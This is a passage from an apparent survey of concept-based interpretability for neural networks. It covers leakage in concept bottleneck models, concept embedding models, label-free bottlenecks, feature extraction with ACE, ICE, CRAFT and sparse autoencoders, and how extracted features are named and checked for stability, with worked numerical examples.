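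They also built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true, and gave a joint model only two of the concepts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. An extra unlabelled neuron, meant to hold the missing concept, didn't reliably do so, and the other neurons still leaked.

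One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer, and accuracy fell to near chance, as it should. But many rounded scores together can still leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Independent training, which Margeloiu and colleagues favour, prevents g from learning the leaked signal, but in the bird experiment its error rate was about four percentage points higher than that of joint training.

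### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

A score can also be wrong if the model predicts "curved beak" from something other than the beak, and rounding doesn't fix this. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for the bird concepts and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, though they warn that saliency maps may not be suited to checking this. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used more direct tests in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

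If every bird of a species is given the same labels for 112 attributes, a network that recognises the species can predict all the labels correctly without detecting the beak. The dataset also has separate labels for each photograph, which agree with the species-wide labels only 82% of the time. Bottleneck models match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time, so they must be predicting some attributes that the annotator didn't see in the photograph.

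Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the attributes recorded for each photograph, without the picture itself. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 73% for a joint bottleneck model trained on the species-wide labels. A network that relied only on these attributes could score higher than 37.5%, because each picture's labels came from a single online worker, who sometimes made mistakes, and a network can detect degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the gap is too large to credit the bottleneck model's accuracy to its concepts without further evidence.

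To test how much the concept scores drew on the rest of the picture, one experiment used models in which each score depended on a single small patch. A linear classifier trained on the concept scores named 72% of species correctly when the scores could draw on the whole picture, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Part of this drop occurred because small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise. Concept accuracy fell from 96% with the whole picture to 90% with the larger patches and 76% with the smaller ones.

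Even with 33-pixel patches, the highest response was often in the wrong place. When the model was trained on species-wide labels, the highest response for a body attribute was near the right part of the bird in only 18% of cases, compared with 80% for head attributes. The model was inferring body attributes from the head, which reveals the species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46%. The source of the labels therefore matters as much as the architecture, and high concept accuracy is poor evidence that a score is based on the named part.

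### Giving each concept more room

A single number per concept is a tight limit, especially if the user's list leaves out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a list of numbers instead. For every photograph, the model computes two vectors per concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

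c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If p is 0.1 and an expert can see that the concept is present, she sets p to 1, and the model passes on c⁺ alone. During training, the researchers make such corrections at random so that g learns to respond to them. They report that the model's accuracy is comparable to or better than that of ordinary networks, and that it improves more from corrections than standard bottleneck models do.

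The drawback is that the model is harder to interpret. In the zebra example, a user could multiply the "striped" score by its weight to get its contribution to the answer. Here, c⁺ differs from picture to picture. A zebra might have c⁺ = (2, 1) for "striped" and a tiger (2, −1), both with p = 1. The user sees the same "striped" score for both, but g can use the second number to tell them apart.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the concept scores shown to users leave out. With labels for individual photographs, a concept embedding model was 67.5% accurate at identifying species, but a linear classifier given only its concept scores was 52.2% accurate. When they trained the model on species-wide labels and blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same blurring changed the model's choice of species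 in 19% of cases, and the scores would have shown a user almost no reason for the change.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and few people will use a much less accurate model just to avoid leakage. He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and is in a part of the layer that interventions don't change. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss that measures the model's errors on the task after all its concepts are set to their true values.

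He tested this on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had 500 unlabelled neurons beside the 22 concept neurons, which made leakage easy. With the extra loss, it named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck model, and it improved when someone corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the independent model's five largest. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. When the model with unlabelled neurons was trained without the extra loss, it shared only 2 with the independent model.

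This is good evidence that leaky models can respond sensibly to corrections. The case that they are equally readable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if g receives only 22 yes-or-no values, those values fully determine the answer, including a wrong one. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed numbers also contribute, and agreement on the five largest weights doesn't show how much those numbers contribute together. A user who mainly wants to correct mistakes may reasonably accept this, but an auditor looking for hidden cues should not.

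### Bottlenecks without hand annotation

Each of these models comes with explanations of its own predictions, not those of a network the user already had. If a hospital's fracture detector relies on the type of scanner, training a separate bottleneck model won't reveal this, even if the two are equally accurate, because the new model may have learned to use the bone instead.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) comes closer by reusing the trained network. It keeps the early layers unchanged, measures their output along a CAV for each concept, and trains a new final layer on these measurements. The CAVs still have the same problems as before, so if the "grass" direction also partly represents "cow", the new final layer receives a mix of the two.

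On its own, such a model is often much less accurate than an ordinary network, as *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) points out. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a common fix, a side channel that also passes the original activations to the final layer. This restores accuracy, but the answer no longer depends on the concepts alone. With or without the side channel, the explanation applies to the new final layer. If the original final layer ignored "grass" and the new one uses it, the explanation misleads the user about the original network.

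The post-hoc method needs either labelled examples for its CAVs or an image-text model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. In the original method, the CLIP option works only if CLIP's own image network is the one being turned into a bottleneck model. Label-free bottlenecks need no hand-labelled concept examples and work with other networks too. Given the class names, a language model lists visual properties of each class. CLIP then scores every training picture against every property, and these scores replace the hand-made labels. The method learns a direction in the existing network for each property, so that pictures' readings along it follow their CLIP scores, and trains a final layer on these readings.

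### Are they still the user's concepts?

In a label-free bottleneck, a language model generates the list of properties and CLIP determines which pictures fit them. The user supplies the class names and can delete properties from the list. If a concept is defined as a function on inputs, this is a large change, because CLIP's scores now set the function's values. When a doctor labels pictures for "bone spur", her judgement sets the values for those pictures, and CLIP's scores may not match it. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test in which label-free models kept 87–90% of a concept's score after the region showing it was deleted from the picture. A user can still check a proposed concept the way one checks a probe, by labelling fresh pictures and comparing those labels with the concept's scores. This requires some hand annotation, though far less than labelling a whole training set.

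*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) finds concepts without even using class names. An image-and-language model writes several descriptions of each unlabelled picture, and CLIP gives high scores to descriptions that fit their own picture better than other pictures. The researchers then train the image-and-language model to prefer its higher-scoring descriptions, and repeat the process ten times. A simple classifier using the resulting concepts identified the bird species correctly 85.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for label-free bottlenecks in the same test.

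This doesn't settle whether the scores measure the concepts they are named for. The generated vocabulary may be more informative than the 112 attributes behind the 37.5% figure, but CLIP's scores are also continuous numbers computed from the whole bird, so they can leak information beyond the named concepts. Another result from the same work is more useful to someone worried about hidden cues. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches appear beside harmless lesions, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The generated concepts included the patches, and removing the training pictures flagged by these concepts cut the patch-induced error rate on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. It helped that the concepts came from the pictures, because a doctor's list probably wouldn't have included coloured patches.

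### Finer concepts and language models

Another way to reduce the labelling needed is to ask people to label only broad concepts. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start from a concept embedding model trained with labels such as "contains vegetables". They collect the vectors for this concept from all the pictures in which the model detects it, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary becomes a possible sub-concept, which a person can name, perhaps "contains onions", by looking at the pictures that activate it most. The user therefore specifies only the parent concept, while the sub-concepts are features that someone names after they are found.

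A new model then learns both levels. It estimates the parent's probability by averaging the probability of the most likely sub-concept that implies the parent with 1 minus the probability of the most likely one that rules it out. If "contains onions" has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely sub-concept of "no vegetables" has 0.3, the estimate is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. A user can correct the model at either level. Hill and colleagues report competitive accuracy and say corrections to the discovered sub-concepts improve it. They also ran a user study and tested the method on computer-generated kitchen scenes, where the contents of every picture are known.

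Concept-bottleneck language models apply the same design to text. A layer of named concepts, such as "positive" or "about sport", comes before the step that chooses the next word, so a user can read the values or change one to steer the text. A short list of concepts may be enough for a model that only sorts reviews into good and bad. Writing fluent text also requires grammar, facts and many distinctions that nobody has listed, so a model that generates text needs an unlabelled channel beside the named one. This channel creates the same problem as the 500 unnamed neurons. If it also encodes whether a review is positive, setting "positive" to zero may change very little, so a user would have to test the control before relying on it.

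## How are features extracted from inside a network?

The simplest quantity to read from a layer is the output of one neuron, but treating each neuron as a feature often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. A neuron in a language model might become active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. An observer who sees such a neuron, called polysemantic, become active can't tell which of the three is present, or which is the reason when the neuron raises the score of an answer.

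Feature-extraction methods therefore look for better directions in activation space than those of single neurons. They learn a dictionary of directions without concept labels and describe each activation as a mixture of these directions.

### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three properties, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, which here leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

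If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each register at half their true strength. The arrangement works well only if the properties rarely occur together. It also makes the first neuron polysemantic, because its value changes with all three properties.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks trained on artificial data can store more properties than they have dimensions when each property is rare, although the stored properties interfere with one another somewhat.

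A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. In the simplest, the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. If two neurons store feature A along (0.71, 0.71) and feature B along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. The other two causes are features that the network represents non-linearly and representations that it composes without having separate features.

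Which method can work depends on why individual neurons don't match single properties. If the directions are rotated relative to the neurons, a dictionary with one entry per neuron is large enough. With superposition, the dictionary needs more entries than there are neurons. If the network doesn't represent a property as a direction, no dictionary of directions will capture it properly.

Researchers also disagree about how bad neurons are as units of analysis. Some recent work on language models traced behaviours to sets of neurons that were as small as the corresponding sets of learned features and accounted for the behaviours equally well. But a neuron that is useful for tracing a computation can still be hard to describe in words.

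### Clustering pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which automatically collects examples for TCAV. The user supplies a trained classifier and some pictures of one class, and ACE finds groups of similar picture fragments to test.

Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 training pictures of a class and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gave 7,250 segments per class. The coarse segments tend to capture whole objects, and the finer ones tend to capture parts and textures. They enlarged each segment to the size of a normal picture, filled the space around it with grey, and recorded its activations in a late layer of Inception V3.

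They then grouped the activations by k-means, which places 25 centres in activation space, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps. They kept only the 40 segments closest to each centre and discarded clusters that came from just a few pictures. If one police van is parked on grass, for example, the grass segments may form a cluster that has nothing to do with police vans in general. They used each remaining cluster as the concept pictures for an ordinary TCAV score.

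Surprisingly, the most important cluster for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. For carousels, too, the lights mattered more than the seats. A user who chose the concepts might never have tested jerseys or lights.

The clusters also had a large effect on the network's answers. When the researchers removed the segments in the five most important clusters, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network still classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly, so its answers for those classes depended little on how the parts were arranged. Random guessing among its 1,000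 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

People also found the clusters coherent. About 30 participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts.

ACE can only find features that show up as a patch of pixels, so it would miss something like "crowded" or "symmetrical". The grey filling may affect the activations. Some clusters look like duplicates, such as the separate ones for wavy, calm and shiny sea. ACE also scores its clusters with TCAV, so it has the same problem with entangled directions.

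### Splitting an activation into parts

Clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, so a segment that shows both fur and grass has to count as one or the other. Factorisation instead describes each activation as a sum of dictionary directions, each multiplied by a coefficient.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has the directions (1, 1) and (0, 2). A picture with the activations (3, 5) then splits into

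(3, 5) = 3·(1, 1) + 1·(0, 2).

If only the final linear step remains, each feature's contribution to the class score is its coefficient times the amount one unit of the feature adds. Suppose the class weights are (0.5, 1) and the constant is zero. One unit of the first feature adds 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 to the score, and one unit of the second adds 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The first feature has a coefficient of 3 and contributes 4.5, while the second has a coefficient of 1 and contributes 2. The total is 6.5, the same score the network computes from the neurons as 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 5.

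A TCAV score, which describes a whole class, can't account for the score of a single picture in this way.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, built their method, ICE, on this idea. They stack the activations from many pictures into a table V, with one row for each position in each picture's activation grid. They then look for a table of coefficients S and a dictionary P that make

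V ≈ S·P

as accurate as possible, with no negative numbers in S or P. A standard way to do this is to fix the dictionary and find the best coefficients, then fix the coefficients and find the best dictionary, and repeat. Since no entry can be negative, features can only add to each other. An ear plus an eye may make up part of a dog's face, but the method can't describe a patch as "a face minus an ear".

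Each grid position gets its own coefficients, so ICE can show where in the picture a feature is present. A feature's contribution to the score is its average coefficient over the grid multiplied by its class weight.

The user can run the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network to measure how much the dictionary misses. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of building dictionaries with 5 to 50 entries for image classifiers of everyday objects and of birds. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions that capture the most variation and allows negative coefficients, reproduced the networks' answers best. Non-negative factorisation came close, though the gap widened as the dictionary grew. Clustering did worst because it replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. In their tests with people, the non-negative directions were the most interpretable,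 which is the main reason to use non-negative factorisation despite its slightly less accurate reconstruction.

The split is not always unique. The activation (3, 5) is also 3·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1), and with that dictionary the contributions are 1.5 and 5 instead of 4.5 and 2. Both pairs add up to the same score. Fitting many pictures at once with a small dictionary rules out most alternatives, but more than one may remain.

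### CRAFT: crops, finer layers and a different measure of importance

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses non-negative factorisation but applies it to random rectangular crops of pictures. Modern image networks often see crops during training, so crops should disturb the activations less than segments surrounded by grey. The crops come from pictures that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. Each dictionary has 25 entries.

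Late layers tend to merge different things that belong to the same class, which can make a feature hard to understand. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that activate the feature most strongly and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. A vague feature for "parachute" might then split into several clearer ones.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number m between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network on the altered activations, and repeats this many times. The importance of feature i is its total Sobol index,

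importance of i = E[variance of the output when only m_i changes] / total variance of the output,

where E is the average over the values of the other random numbers. In the example above, the output is 4.5m₁ + 2m₂. The variance is proportional to the square of each contribution, so the first feature's importance is 4.5² / (4.5² + 2²) = 0.84, and the second's is 0.16.

The total Sobol index can detect features that matter only in combination. In the earlier "exclusive or" example, where the output was c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, each concept had a neutral TCAV score of 0.5. If both concepts are present and the random numbers scale them, each has a total Sobol index of 1, because neither affects the output independently of the other. When Fel and colleagues removed features in order of importance, the class score fell faster using the Sobol ranking than using TCAV's. But this test removes features from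 the activations, not from the picture, so the altered activations may be unlike any that a real picture would produce.

In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". Fel and colleagues interpreted the two CRAFT features that most influenced this answer as dirt and ski pants. Pictures of shovels often show people in ski pants clearing snow, so the network had probably learned to associate such clothes with shovels.

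To test whether these explanations help people, Fel and colleagues asked online participants to predict a network's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without an explanation. The score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

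| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps of where features are | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best saliency map for that task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a lot on the husky task, which used a biased network. Participants who saw its explanations predicted the network's answers correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanations. On the leaves task, CRAFT's advantage over the best saliency map was only 0.02, which is too small to mean much with 22 to 32 people in each of the CRAFT and ACE groups. On the fox task, chosen because the network's mistakes are hard to understand, no type of explanation improved participants' predictions. CRAFT users were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers.

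The results suggest that extracted features are most useful when a network relies on a simple cue that people can recognise once they see it. The study didn't include user-specified concepts, so it doesn't show whether CRAFT is better than TCAV for this purpose.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually analyse one class at a time, so a few dozen features may be enough. A language model has no comparable short list of classes, so its dictionary needs to cover a huge range of topics. If the model uses superposition, the dictionary also needs more entries than the layer has neurons.

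A dictionary this large can rebuild the same activation in many ways. For example, with the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (3, 3) can be three units of the third entry or three units each of the first two. A sparse autoencoder favours the solution that uses fewer entries, on the assumption that any one passage involves only a few of the many subjects in a collection of texts.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the layer's activations z into a value u_i for each of the m dictionary entries:

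u_i = max(0, w_i·z + β_i).

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction d_i by its value and adds the results and a constant vector b, which gives the rebuilt activations ẑ:

ẑ = u_1d_1 + u_2d_2 + … + u_md_m + b.

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(u_1 + u_2 + … + u_m).

The first term is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ pushes more of the values to zero. The network being explained stays unchanged and only supplies the activations.

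In the two-neuron layer with three properties, the activations are (1, 0) when only A is present. The values (1, 0, 0) rebuild these activations exactly, but so do (2, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so the penalty pushes training toward the first, which correctly describes A as the only property present.

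The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features, because smaller values reduce the penalty. If A's value is t, the loss is (1 − t)² + 0.1t, which is lowest at t = 0.95 instead of 1.

A common alternative drops the penalty and uses a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 become 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.7. This lets the user choose how many features describe each activation, but it sets the same limit for a simple word and a complicated one. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k autoencoders with a single-layer encoder and decoder as a common design in recent work, with variations to fix problems such as entries that never become active.

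A related network, the transcoder, uses the activations of one layer to predict those of a later layer. Its features describe a step in the computation, whereas those of a sparse autoencoder describe the state of a single layer.

Kůr and colleagues treat all these methods as an encoder and a decoder, which makes the differences easy to see:

| Method | Training material | Feature values for one activation | Size of the dictionary |
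|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments of one class's pictures | 1 for the nearest cluster, 0 for the rest | Up to 25 |
| ICE | Grid positions in one class's pictures | Any non-negative numbers | 5 to 50 in the tests |
| CRAFT | Crops from one class's pictures | Any non-negative numbers | 25 |
| Sparse autoencoder for a language model | Activations from a large body of text | Non-negative, with few above zero | Thousands to millions |

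ICE and CRAFT have to search for the best-fitting coefficients for each new picture. A sparse autoencoder is practical for long texts because its encoder computes its values in a single step.

### What they found in language models

In 2023, a team at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a small language model with a single transformer layer and extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. Peng and colleagues give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples of features from this work. In 2024, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet scaled the method up to a dictionary of about 34 million entries. One of its features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

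Later autoencoder suites cover more of each model instead of using ever larger dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, includes autoencoders for every layer, and its largest dictionaries have about a million entries.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so these figures don't measure how many features a model contains. A larger dictionary can divide a broad feature into narrower ones, and there may be no size at which the list of features is complete.

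Peng and colleagues collect examples of features from various studies. Some respond to a subject, such as the Byzantine Empire or the symptoms of meningitis. The Byzantine feature is active for passages in English, French and Spanish, so it can't depend only on particular English words. Other features respond to the form of the text, such as ending in "it", or to the model's situation, such as being unable to answer a question.

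The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its training data. One trained on news headlines had features for protests, cats and economic inequality. Another, trained on speeches in the US Congress, had features for criticism of Congress's inaction and for people called Katie or Kathryn. These examples were selected, and the features were named afterwards, so they show that some features are recognisable but not what share of an autoencoder's features are.

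### Reading a feature and writing it

Reconstruction-based methods treat errors of the same size alike, whether or not the network's output depends on them. They can therefore easily miss a feature that strongly influences the output but changes the activations only slightly. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) proposes an alternative for image networks that doesn't aim to reconstruct the activations.

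They learn two directions for each feature, one to measure how strongly the feature is present and another to show how it changes the activations. The two can differ. In the earlier brightness example, the best direction for detecting the concept was (0.707, −0.707), but the concept changed the activations along (1, 0).

To find the reading directions, the method groups activations into clusters so that each activation belongs to only a few. If r is the reading along such a direction, the writing direction s is

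s = cov(z, r) / var(r),

which measures how much each neuron's activation typically changes as the reading goes up. For the six pictures in the brightness example, this formula gives a vector along (1, 0), as it should.

The search also uses the rest of the network, through a part of the loss that favours features that affect the output. It encourages the network's prediction to be uncertain when an activation leaves the feature detectors uncertain. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the method recovered the correct directions in artificial data, and that its features often scored much better on measures of interpretability than those from PCA or non-negative factorisation. These measures compare features with objects that people have labelled in pictures, so a real feature that nobody has labelled does not raise the score.

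### How much of the output do the features preserve?

Rebuilt activations are never exactly right, so the network's output may change when they replace the originals. Kůr and colleagues show how large this change can be. They define three errors, each as a root mean square over many inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the network's original output and its output when it uses the rebuilt activations.
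- The completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the original output from the feature values alone.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

If the activations move by some distance, the output moves by at most L times that distance. For example, if L is 5 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error and the completeness error are each at most 5 × 0.2 = 1.

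The first inequality holds because one way to predict the output from the features is to decode them and run the rest of the network, and the best predictor can't do worse than that. The second follows from applying the limit L to every input and averaging. For a single class score computed by a final linear layer, L is the length of the class's weight vector. With the weights (0.5, 1) from the earlier example, L is about 1.12.

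The actual error in the class score depends on the direction of the reconstruction error. If the rebuilt activations differ from (3, 5) by (0.1, 0.2), the score changes by 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.25, the most that an error of this length can cause. If they differ by (0.2, −0.1), which is just as long, the score changes by 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.

Partial cancellation seems common. Kůr and colleagues tested five kinds of dictionary on ResNet-50, including clustering, non-negative factorisation and a small sparse autoencoder. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound. In the activation grid one step earlier, it was about a tenth, because errors at different positions in the picture partly cancelled too. The bound guarantees a maximum, but the actual error can be much smaller, so finding it requires measuring it directly.

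Like completeness measured by accuracy, these averages can hide rare cues. A fidelity error of 1 can come from an error of 10 on one input in a hundred and none on the others.

Kůr and colleagues also examine when the contributions of the features add up to the score, as 4.5 and 2 did. If both the decoder and the rest of the network are linear, the contributions always add up to the score computed from the rebuilt activations. A feature's contribution is then also the same whether it is measured by adding the feature on its own, removing it from the full set, or multiplying its value by its gradient. In an earlier layer, where non-linear steps follow, these three measures can disagree, so a user has to know which one an explanation uses.

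The bound doesn't apply to a TCAV probe, because the probe has no decoder to rebuild the activations. One advantage of extracted features is that a user can measure how much of the network's output a dictionary leaves unexplained, which a single concept direction doesn't allow.

But a small error is no evidence that a person can interpret the features. A dictionary with one entry for each neuron, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two neurons, rebuilds every activation exactly, so all three errors are zero. Yet its features are just the original neurons, so if a neuron responded to legal text, DNA and Hebrew, the matching feature does too.

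## How do extracted features get names, and how reliable are they?

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions. Entry 20,417 has a value for every input, but training never links it to a word. To name it, someone has to find a concept that is present when the value is high and absent when it is zero. In the earlier notation, the feature supplies the function e(h(x)), and naming it means looking for a concept c that takes nearly the same values. Feature extraction starts without human concepts but needs them at this step, and the choice of examples matters as much as it does for a CAV.

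When we name a feature, we also assume that it is stable. Even a sensible name can give a false picture of the network if a second training run produces a different dictionary of features, or if the "dog" feature doesn't activate on huskies.

### Overlap with outlined objects

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names a unit by comparing the regions where it is active with the outlines that people have drawn. Write M(x) for the region of picture x where the unit's activity exceeds a high threshold, and L(x) for the region that people outlined for a concept. The score is the intersection over union,

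IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where |·| counts pixels and both sums run over all the pictures. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score.

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 300 pixels and people outlined 500 pixels as "striped", with 200 pixels in both. The IoU is 200 / (300 + 500 − 200) = 0.33. If people outlined 900 pixels as "animal" and 240 of them overlap with the unit's regions, the IoU is 240 / (300 + 900 − 240) = 0.25. The unit is named "striped", although it overlaps more with animals, because the IoU is lower when the unit misses more of a concept's area.

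The best-matching name can still fit badly. Bau and colleagues accepted matches with an IoU above 0.04. In the example, an overlap of 31 pixels between the unit and "striped" would have been enough. The method can also choose names only from its list, so a unit that responds to an angler's fingers around a fish might be named "hand".

### Descriptions written by a language model

Text rarely comes with its concepts already marked, and naming a million features by hand is impractical, so researchers often ask a language model to name them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. To test the description, a language model uses only that description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, or how strongly. The description's score is how closely these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

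The score depends heavily on which passages the test includes. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages. The 100 that activate it most strongly are about baseball, and the other 900 are about other sports. A model that reads only those 100 will probably describe the feature as "baseball". If the test mixes some of those 100 with passages that don't activate the feature, the description can get a perfect score. If the test draws at random from all 1,000, the description identifies only about one in ten.

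### Labels that people have already applied

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) avoid generated descriptions by using labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and recorded which features of a published sparse autoencoder were active on each token. They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a set share of the tokens, and compared the results with the users' tags.

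Rare tags make ordinary scores hard to compare, so they used a calibrated version of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)).

Here TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a reference share that the researchers choose.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature is present in 80 of these and in 40 others. Ordinary F1, with c = 1, is 160 / (160 + 40 + 20) = 0.73. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which makes c about 10 and lowers the score to 0.27.

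Jørgensen and Hansen found that this heavy penalty for false positives helped a great deal, even though many false positives come from missing tags. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may discuss Europe without a "Europe" tag, so a feature for Europe that is correctly active there counts as a false positive. Their explanation is that the penalty favours a higher threshold, so the feature counts as present only in posts where it is active on many tokens. Users are more likely to have tagged the main topic of such posts.

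They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. Even if every pair contained a different feature, that would cover only 550 of the about 131,000 features in a layer. The method therefore finds well-supported names for only a small selection of features.

### A name can fit one dataset and fail on another

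A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to test it. For example, a neuron that responds to legal text, DNA and Hebrew would look like a legal neuron if tested only on court rulings, and like a DNA neuron if tested only on genetics papers. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this problem in the language network BERT and called it an interpretability illusion. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's summary, it possibly arose because the neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem when they named an image network's neurons using two different picture collections.

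Dictionary features can be polysemantic too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature from a dictionary with 4,096 entries that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A larger dictionary had separate features for the films and the electrical device. A user who named the original feature from mathematics questions would have had no reason to suspect that it also responded to the films.

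Testing a name on several different datasets can expose such mistakes. Another check is to strengthen the feature and see what the model writes. When Jørgensen and Hansen did this, the model included the tagged topic almost as well as when they asked for it directly. This is good evidence of how the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show that the feature is active only for that topic. In the example above, strengthening the feature might produce mathematics every time, and the user would still not know about the robots.

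### Would a second training run find the same features?

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training each autoencoder three times, pairing its entries with those from the other runs, and comparing their directions by cosine similarity. For a standard autoencoder with 12,288 entries, trained on the image-text model CLIP, only about 4,000 entries had an average similarity above 0.7 to their partners. About two thirds of the entries depended considerably on the starting point.

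An unstable feature can still be useful. It may respond reliably to dogs even if another run represents dogs with a different set of features. But presenting it as one of the network's own basic parts would be a mistake, as would concluding that the network lacks a concept because one dictionary has no feature for it.

### Why data alone don't settle the question

Suppose two hidden factors, s₁ and s₂, vary independently along standard bell curves and together produce the data. Now define two other factors,

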